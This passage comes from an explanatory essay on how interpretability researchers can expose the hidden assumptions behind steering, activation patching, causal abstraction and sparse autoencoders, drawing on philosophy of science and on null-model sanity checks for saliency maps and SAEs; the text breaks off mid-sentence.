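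The deductions hold only if researchers want one feature per concept. Two ReLU features can together identify the medium objects. If one is active above 1.5 and the other above 2.5, the medium objects are those that activate only the first. Researchers therefore need the flat-boundary assumption if they label features one at a time, but not if they interpret them in combination. An auditor who looks only at the architecture will miss this difference and may attribute to the encoder an assumption that comes from how people read its output.

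Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial concepts were also mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence can be sarcastic, French and about tax at once. They designed an alternative called SpaDE, which scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. They state that SpaDE itself assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another.

### Compare methods side by side

Some assumptions are easier to see by comparing methods across a field than by reading one paper. A researcher can make a table with the field's methods in rows and their design choices in columns, then look for columns where nearly every entry is the same. The next step is to find out whether anyone tested that choice or whether each team adopted it from earlier work.

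Jin and colleagues' comparison of steering methods is a table of this kind. With their own method included, it covers twelve:

| Design choice | Methods that make it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The edit depends on the current activation | 10 |
| The edit takes several steps | 5 |
| The edit uses context from other positions | 5 |
| Training needs only positive examples of the concept | 3 |
| The method handles a new concept without retraining | 2 |

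The single step is common, but many methods don't use it. The methods are most alike in the first and last columns, where all but two adapt to the activation and all but two need retraining for each new concept.

Jin and colleagues mark only the five methods in the third row as "per-token", a label they define narrowly. A method gets a cross in that column if its edit varies between tokens only because the activations vary. Seven methods get a cross, but fewer than seven are position-invariant in the strict sense of giving every token the same vector.

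The entries also show that methods with several steps usually use other positions too. Six methods take one step and ignore other positions, and four take several steps and use them. Only two methods make just one of these changes: AcT uses other positions in a single step, and TruthFlow takes several steps without using other positions. A researcher comparing the scores of existing methods would therefore have trouble telling whether the extra steps or the other positions had helped.

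Counts like these depend heavily on who made the table. Jin and colleagues chose both the methods and the columns, and theirs is the only method with a tick in every column. They also gave each method one row, so a technique used in a hundred papers counts the same as one that appeared last month.

The choice of columns is the more serious problem, because people seldom add a column for something they have never thought of varying. Jafari and colleagues sort steering methods by other properties, namely what geometry a method assumes, where in the network it makes the change, and how it computes the change. Their scheme shows how many methods edit the residual stream, which Jin and colleagues' table does not, but it doesn't separately record the number of steps. Researchers are less likely to miss a shared choice if they take columns from rival teams and from the restrictions in formulas and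 losses.

### Ask what the conclusion needs

A formula may impose many restrictions that make no difference to the conclusions drawn from it. Researchers can find the ones that matter by writing the conclusion as one sentence and the evidence as another, then asking what else must be true for the conclusion to follow from the evidence.

It helps to try to build a case in which the evidence is the same and the conclusion is false. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a tiny example. An activation takes one of two values, u or v, each half the time. One explanation has two concepts:

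- a, present three quarters of the time, which produces u in two thirds of cases and v in one third
- b, present one quarter of the time, which always produces v.

This gives u with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as required. A rival explanation also has two concepts, c and d, each present half the time, where c always produces u and d always produces v. Both explanations predict the same frequencies of u and v, so no amount of data on those frequencies can decide between them. But when v appears, a and b are equally likely under the first explanation, while under the second the concept is certainly d. Anyone who concludes that d was present must therefore assume that each concept always produces the same activation, and building the rival explanation lets the auditor name this missing assumption exactly.

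In *Position*, Lin and Liu apply this kind of question to published interpretability papers. In one of these, Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2. The circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Lin and Liu list three requirements for concluding that this circuit causes the behaviour. The circuit must include every route the model uses to get the answer. Patching must not activate a parallel route that the model normally does not use. And the measure of success, how strongly the model prefers one name to the other, must capture the behaviour.

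They give similar lists for the other main methods:

| Method | Evidence that papers usually report | What a causal conclusion also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | replacing an activation changes the output | the parts found carry the whole effect; patching wakes no idle route; the output measure captures the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoders | turning up a feature changes behaviour | the dictionary matches the model's own features; they do not break into simpler ones; each has one meaning; none that matters is missing |
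| Causal abstraction | the network matches a simpler algorithm | the match holds under intervention; the search found a real match and did not create one |
| Probing with ablation | removing a represented property changes behaviour | the property sits in a small part of the network; the removal is complete; the change in behaviour reflects that property |

For each assumption, researchers using their templates state the evidence for it, a result that would count against it, and what happens to the conclusion if it is false. There is already evidence against some of these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. This makes it hard to argue that either SAE's dictionary is the set of features the model itself uses.

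Lin and Liu also audited how often papers disclose such assumptions. They chose ten papers from the four areas, and one person coded each paper on four points: what kind of causal claim the abstract makes, whether the main text states the assumptions behind it, whether the paper includes a test that could have refuted them, and whether it offers a validation score in their place. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four stated none. None fully tested its assumptions, though three included a sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation score as a substitute and three did so in part. The other two did not, and both were about how validation goes wrong.

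In a larger audit of thirty papers, two coders again recorded no section dedicated to assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score. But the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract can't show whether the paper contains a section on assumptions. Finding none in thirty therefore adds almost nothing to the earlier finding of none in ten.

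The coders also disagreed most on the point that matters most here, whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same code 57 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.26, compared with 0.43 to 0.56 on the other three points. Lin and Liu take the low figure as a sign that papers do not state assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts were too short to judge. The audit supports the claim that ten prominent papers lacked a clear statement of the assumptions their causal conclusions needed but, as Lin and Liu say, it cannot show how common the problem is.

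Their hardest coding decision points to how this procedure usually goes wrong. The coder had to decide whether a phrase such as "causal interventions" named a technique or asserted a cause. Eight of the ten abstracts made causal claims only implicitly, but three of those eight would have counted as explicit under a looser rule. Overstating a paper's conclusion makes it seem to need more assumptions, so an auditor who does this can find fault with almost any paper. Auditors can guard against this by copying out the paper's own sentence before listing what it requires.

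## What a test can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector that should make a model more sycophantic, and it has no effect. The model may not represent sycophancy as a direction, the same edit may not work at every token position, or the vector may be a poor estimate. If the model does become more sycophantic, the vector may be how the model represents sycophancy, or it may be one of many vectors with the same effect.

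The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. In holist underdetermination, a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions to give up. In contrastive underdetermination, a successful prediction may support a rival theory just as well.

### Which assumption to blame for a failure

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the holist problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that a physicist cannot derive a prediction from a single hypothesis without adding auxiliary hypotheses about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

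Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on light. Newton and his followers held that light is a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many physicists thought this settled the matter. Duhem replied that the result counted only against the whole system behind the Newtonian prediction, so physicists could have kept the idea that light is made of particles and changed another assumption in the system.

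Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes right, but always doing so to protect a successful theory is a mistake. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and this led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Mercury's orbit remained a puzzle until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

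The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, can drop the belief, or can decide that they are on a different street or even hallucinating. Quine concluded that people can hold on to any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that although people could do this, nobody had shown that it is always reasonable. Quine's defenders answer that standards of reasonableness are beliefs too, and so can also be revised. Laudan's point still matters in practice, because a researcher seldom has to take hallucination seriously, but does need a way to weigh the few plausible explanations.

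### Dividing the blame with probabilities

In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) argued that when evidence bears on several hypotheses only as a group, probability theory limits how scientists may rationally change their belief in each one.

Here is an illustration. A researcher gives a core thesis a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary hypothesis 0.6, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, a certain result cannot happen. Under every other combination, the result is equally likely. Then it happens. The researcher strikes out the combination in which both are true, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and divides the others by the 0.46 that remains:

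| Core thesis | Auxiliary | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The core thesis is true only in the second row of the remaining possibilities, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.78. The auxiliary assumption's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.13. After a single failed prediction, the researcher can therefore rationally remain fairly confident in the thesis and largely give up the auxiliary.

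If the researcher repeats the experiment with the same auxiliary and gets the same result, the probabilities don't change, because the first failure already ruled out the thesis and the auxiliary both being true. If each new experiment relies on a different auxiliary, also independent and also at 0.6, the probability of the thesis falls to 0.59 after the second failure and 0.37 after the third. The researcher can also test the auxiliary separately. If such a test had raised the auxiliary's probability to 0.95 beforehand, the first failure would have lowered the thesis from 0.9 to 0.31. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that scientists can decide what to blame in much this way without Bayesian probabilities, by asking how well each auxiliary has stood up to tests of its own.

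These results depend on the starting values. If the 0.9 and the 0.6 are swapped, the same test result leaves the thesis at 0.13 and the auxiliary at 0.78. If researchers give linearity 0.9 because their colleagues do, and their colleagues do so because all their methods assume it, the calculation only restates the community's existing confidence as a precise number. Critics of the Bayesian solution object that Duhem's problem returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

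Failed predictions count even less against tacit assumptions. Leaving an assumption out of the calculation amounts to giving it a probability of 1, which Bayes' rule can never lower. However many predictions fail, the calculation can lower only the probabilities of the hypotheses that someone listed.

### When several explanations fit

The encyclopedia introduces underdetermination with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but doesn't show whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle that, but some underdetermination may be permanent. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could distinguish the two.

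The rivals may also include theories that nobody has thought of. Duhem noted that even decisively refuting the particle theory of light would not have proved that light is a wave, because it could be something else. The philosophy index PhilPapers credits Kyle Stanford with reviving this problem of unconceived alternatives in 2001. Stanford argues from history that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every competitor they knew, while failing to conceive of a later theory that fitted the same evidence.

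One reply is that real rivals are hard to construct. Philosophers have few convincing examples from actual science of rival theories that will always fit the evidence equally well, and the usual example, the competing accounts of quantum mechanics, may yet turn out to involve different predictions. A second reply is that some supposed rivals are too easy to produce to count. One can take any theory and keep only its observable consequences, but Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, objects that this gives no second account of what lies behind the observations. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave a third reply in 1991, arguing that new instruments and new auxiliary hypotheses let old theories make new predictions, so two theories that agree today may disagree later.

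The first reply is much weaker in interpretability. A researcher who takes a small network apart and tries every explanation of a given kind finds many rival explanations.

### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers asked whether the field's usual criteria would identify a single way the network computes XOR, and a single place in the network where this happens.

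In the first of two strategies, researchers listed every circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to the output) and ran each one alone. Eighty-five computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these 85 as logic gates that matched the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

In the second, they began with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could compute each intermediate step. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons with 100 per cent accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

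Those totals overstate the variety somewhat, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. XOR is also a very small task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop after four gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five, however, raised the median number of explanations found by the first strategy from 38 to 910,000. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't predict how many explanations it would have.

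*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) builds on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz studied how much of such a group is needed for a change like this. The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

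The questions had two steps, such as naming the villain of a story after working out its hero. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the correct one in 10 of 11 questions for each of two models and 8 of 10 for a third. Random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect. But the whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, eight in another and seven in the third.

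In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, which makes them rival explanations. This happened for 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions that the full group changed. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check them by having the models write out answers. The pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, and other neurons might have supplied more rival explanations.

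Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a better test can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same results. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, and the effect was similar on new questions. Setting random neurons to zero, the usual control, had almost no effect. These results fit the idea that the 12 neurons carry information about the particular city, but also the idea that they supply a constant signal that the model needs whatever the question. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals, and almost nothing changed, which counts heavily against the first idea.

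### Edits that work by another route

Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a subspace of activations could activate a pathway that is otherwise inactive, and they called the result an interpretability illusion. Lin and Liu's requirements rule out this kind of activation.

A network with three internal numbers is enough to produce one. Given an input x, it computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The number h₁ also carries x but does not affect the output. The number h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

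A researcher now runs the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and tries to patch in the value 5 from another run, where h = (5, 0, 5). The researcher guesses that x lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) and replaces only that component. The component is 0.5 × (1, 1, 0) in the first run and 2.5 × (1, 1, 0) in the second, so the patch adds 2 × (1, 1, 0):

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1), with output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

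The output is what it would be if the researcher had found where the network stores x. Patching h₃, the real route, also gives 5. The patch along (1, 1, 0) works because it moves information from a number that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally inactive. Patching h₁ and h₂ one at a time would expose this, since neither patch changes the output.

Wu and colleagues defended subspace patching against this criticism. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued in part that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. On this view, the two sides had different goals. Someone who only wants to set the output to 5 can use the direction (1, 1, 0), but that direction will mislead someone who wants to know how the network computes its output.

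Steering has a related problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many different vectors can have the same effect. For small edits, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If J turns some vector v₀ into zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

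Take an activation with three coordinates and a model with two output scores. One score equals the first coordinate, the other equals the second, and the output ignores the third:

J = [1 0 0; 0 1 0], v = (2, 1, 0), w = (2, 1, 5)

Jv and Jw both equal (2, 1), so the two vectors steer identically at every strength, even though they point about 66 degrees apart. If the 5 in w were −5, w would point more than 130 degrees from its old direction and still steer the same way. The behavioural test shows that v works, but it cannot show that v is the direction in which the model stores the concept.

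This proof requires a direction in which activations can change without affecting the output, and for full equivalence this must hold on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that activations in two language models vary mostly within a small number of dimensions. Their estimate describes which activations occur, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether changes in the remaining directions would affect the output.

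Their main experiment added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector v and scored the resulting text for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. The average difference from steering with v alone was about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, which is negligible by convention. But in a later test with ordinary prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attributed to noisy classifiers.

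The models' raw scores for the next token did change, however. On the Qwen model, steering for formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by a further 40.9. A vector with no effect on the output would not have moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that switching to an unrelated random vector moved the scores even more, but geometry alone would produce that. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so if the scores respond equally in all directions, adding the perpendicular vector should move them about 0.71 times as far as switching to the random one. On Qwen, this ratio ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. Their experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the proof does, namely that different vectors can get similar marks from a trait classifier while changing the model's output in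 different ways. This still undermines a claim that rests only on those marks.

### Which questions the evidence can answer

When evidence fits several explanations equally well, it can still support a conclusion they share. In the three-dimensional example, v and w imply the same effect of the edit on the output but different directions in which the model stores the concept, so the evidence settles only what the edit will do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues centre their 2026 paper, *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (a different paper from Lin and Liu's), on this distinction. They define an equivalence class as a set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart, and they call a quantity identifiable if it is the same throughout each class and differs between classes.

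They also sort questions by the evidence they require, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association:** do certain activations go together with refusals? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? Patching and steering can answer this for the prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where the model gave a harmful answer, would a different activation have made it refuse?

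Interpretability researchers can rerun the same prompt with a different activation, whereas a doctor cannot go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers making a counterfactual claim must still decide what to hold fixed during the rerun. For example, if later layers compensate for a removed component, its measured effect depends on whether the researcher holds those layers fixed.

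On this account, patching shows that a component is enough to change the output, but not that it is necessary or the only one. Yavuz's separate subsets are an example. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred a claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so the figure is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

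### What is left of causal abstraction without linearity

Causal abstraction is the claim that a network carries out a simpler algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers can't test this claim by dropping every doubtful assumption and relying on the data alone.

Researchers usually test this claim with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces the values of those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into ordinary activations and runs the rest of the network. A good map gives a high interchange-intervention accuracy. The standard method uses a linear map that in effect just rotates the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, so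 Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the map can be nonlinear.

They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, given five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
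- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds for transformers (the type of network behind current language models) before training. The third can fail in theory, because the final layer may be unable to make some tokens the most likely choice, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

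In outline, the theorem holds because each input produces a distinct activation, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Such a map can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network computes. It can identify the input from the activation, find the value the algorithm would have computed and place it in the right coordinates. After the swap, it can convert the result into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

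The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used the task from the GPT-2 circuit, in which a model has to work out which of two people receives something. Their algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia language models of four sizes, of which only the two larger ones learn the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy, although these models had no training and could not do the task. The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, so this result goes beyond it by showing that a trained map can supply an ability the network lacks.

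The choice of map also changed the apparent result in a smaller network that compared pairs of objects. Linear maps matched the algorithm well in early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network carries out the algorithm. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

The dilemma in the title is that researchers who insist on linear maps may miss whatever the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits and a perfect score means nothing. They could choose a map of intermediate complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. They noticed that, for the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. They think this suggests linear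 representation but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have supplied some of the ability.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any physical object runs almost any program, if "running" is defined loosely enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, see the new theorem as a stronger form of that argument. They accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because each map allows control over it. But they deny that each algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs or after further training.

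They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. A child using a general method should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Sutter and colleagues ran a comparable test on their language models. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, as it would be for a lookup table.

Generalisation is therefore a better standard than a high score alone, but it relies on an assumption about how different the new inputs should be. The same maps did well on new sentences containing familiar names. How different the inputs should be depends on what the explanation is supposed to cover. Researchers can at least state their choice before running the test, and critics can dispute it.

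The test therefore needs some limit on the map, but that limit need not be linearity. Researchers could instead use a small non-linear map or require the map to work on unfamiliar names. Steering methods also need a limit. Position invariance may well be false, but a method that could make any edit at every token could make a model write almost anything, sycophantic or not, so its success would reveal little about sycophancy. To test position invariance, researchers need an alternative method that can vary the edit between positions but cannot produce every possible result.

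## Controls with nothing to find or a known answer

Sutter and colleagues showed the weakness of unrestricted alignment maps by using them to get perfect scores on untrained networks. An untrained network can serve as a null model, a system that lacks the structure being sought. If a method finds the structure there anyway, finding it in a trained network is poor evidence that it exists. The opposite control is a system whose mechanism the researchers built in, so they can check whether the method's result is correct. Both tests are easy to run because researchers can copy, scramble or construct a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

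### Choosing a null model

In the first test, a researcher chooses a method and a score and keeps both unchanged. The researcher makes a copy of the system that lacks what the method claims to find but otherwise resembles the original as closely as possible. The whole procedure is run on the copy, including any search for the best layer or setting, because a long search can produce a good score by luck. The researcher repeats this on several random copies and compares their scores with the original's.

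Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the copy should lack.

| Null model | What it removes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | everything the network learned | whether the method describes a trained network correctly |
| Shuffled labels | the link between inputs and labels | what the method picks up from the inputs alone |
| Frozen random directions in an SAE | the SAE's freedom to learn its dictionary | whether the network uses the features |
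| Random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations | all other structure in the activations | whether that structure comes from training or from the text |

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU. Its maps look cleaner, and researchers often relied on visual appeal when they proposed new methods.

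Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until every layer was random, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

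Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed, however much of the network was randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of weights were randomised, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the decision changed almost at once. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those of guided backpropagation.

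Papers soon began to advertise that their methods passed the tests, as the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still includes the weight test as a routine check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-ran the tests and found that methods that don't modify the gradients do respond to random weights.

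In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned what a failure meant. They pointed out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, and a trained network's map should. Similar maps therefore need not mean that the method ignores the network. They built tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Their evidence consists of example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network. A plausible map of an ordinary photograph is still not evidence of that dependence.

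Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned what passing these checks shows. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would score very well, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also found that randomising a layer can leave much of the network's behaviour intact. In one image classifier with connections that skip layers, the outputs before and after randomisation were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Guided backpropagation also beat plain gradients on a different test, which blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls.

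A review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Given these two replies, it is necessary only when randomising the weights changes what the correct explanation is.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the weight test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three random versions of each model. One version was the model before any training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of them kept the trained embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token). As a further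 control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them by automatic interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature from examples that activate it. The language model then uses that description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low.

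Several interpretability researchers replied that the scoring method was largely why the scores did not distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to describe, and a random network has many of them. One feature from a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". An untrained model can have such features as long as each token has a consistent vector, which the noise control removed. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar comparison on a one-layer model in 2023, and their scores did distinguish the trained model from the random one.

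Heap and colleagues' own data support much of this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones it generally stayed low. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

There is also a reason to think the SAEs were describing the random networks correctly. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns it into

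Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

If an input is a sparse combination of directions, Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same few active entries of z but new directions WD. Text is already sparse in this sense because only one token occupies each position, and a random layer can preserve that sparsity. A random transformer is therefore a good null model for learned features but a poor one for sparse structure in general.

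Even given the reply, a high average interpretability score does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. It does not follow that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim this. A researcher can still argue that a particular feature is learned, for instance by showing that it responds to many different words with a common meaning.

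### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

A random transformer tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. In February 2026, when SAEs had already disappointed on several practical tasks, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether it depends on what the SAE learned. They kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE in one of three ways:

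- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features per token:

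| SAE | Explained variance | Identifying a concept from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance matched to activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Matching the random directions to the activations' covariance made a large difference, since a frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions explained only 0.43 of the variance. On automatic interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

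Across three layers of two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on identifying concepts in 21 and on editing in 20. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs in every column of their results, so their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong.

The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest overall, also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction d with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

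d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Training is free to choose u, so d can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature that was nearly perpendicular to r. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of bringing a direction within 0.8 of a given feature, but this does not rule out weaker alignment that is still useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which shrinks the free part from 0.6 to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

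The fully frozen decoder is a stricter null only for claims about directions. With the decoder frozen, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, and automatic interpretability scores depend on that. The frozen encoder is the right null for those scores, and about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. So a readable feature, or a fair score at picking out a concept, does not by itself show that an SAE has learned its features.

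### A significance test for explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and should treat explanations as statistical estimates. The most practical part of the proposal is a significance test. Researchers run their method on the real network and on B null networks, and compute

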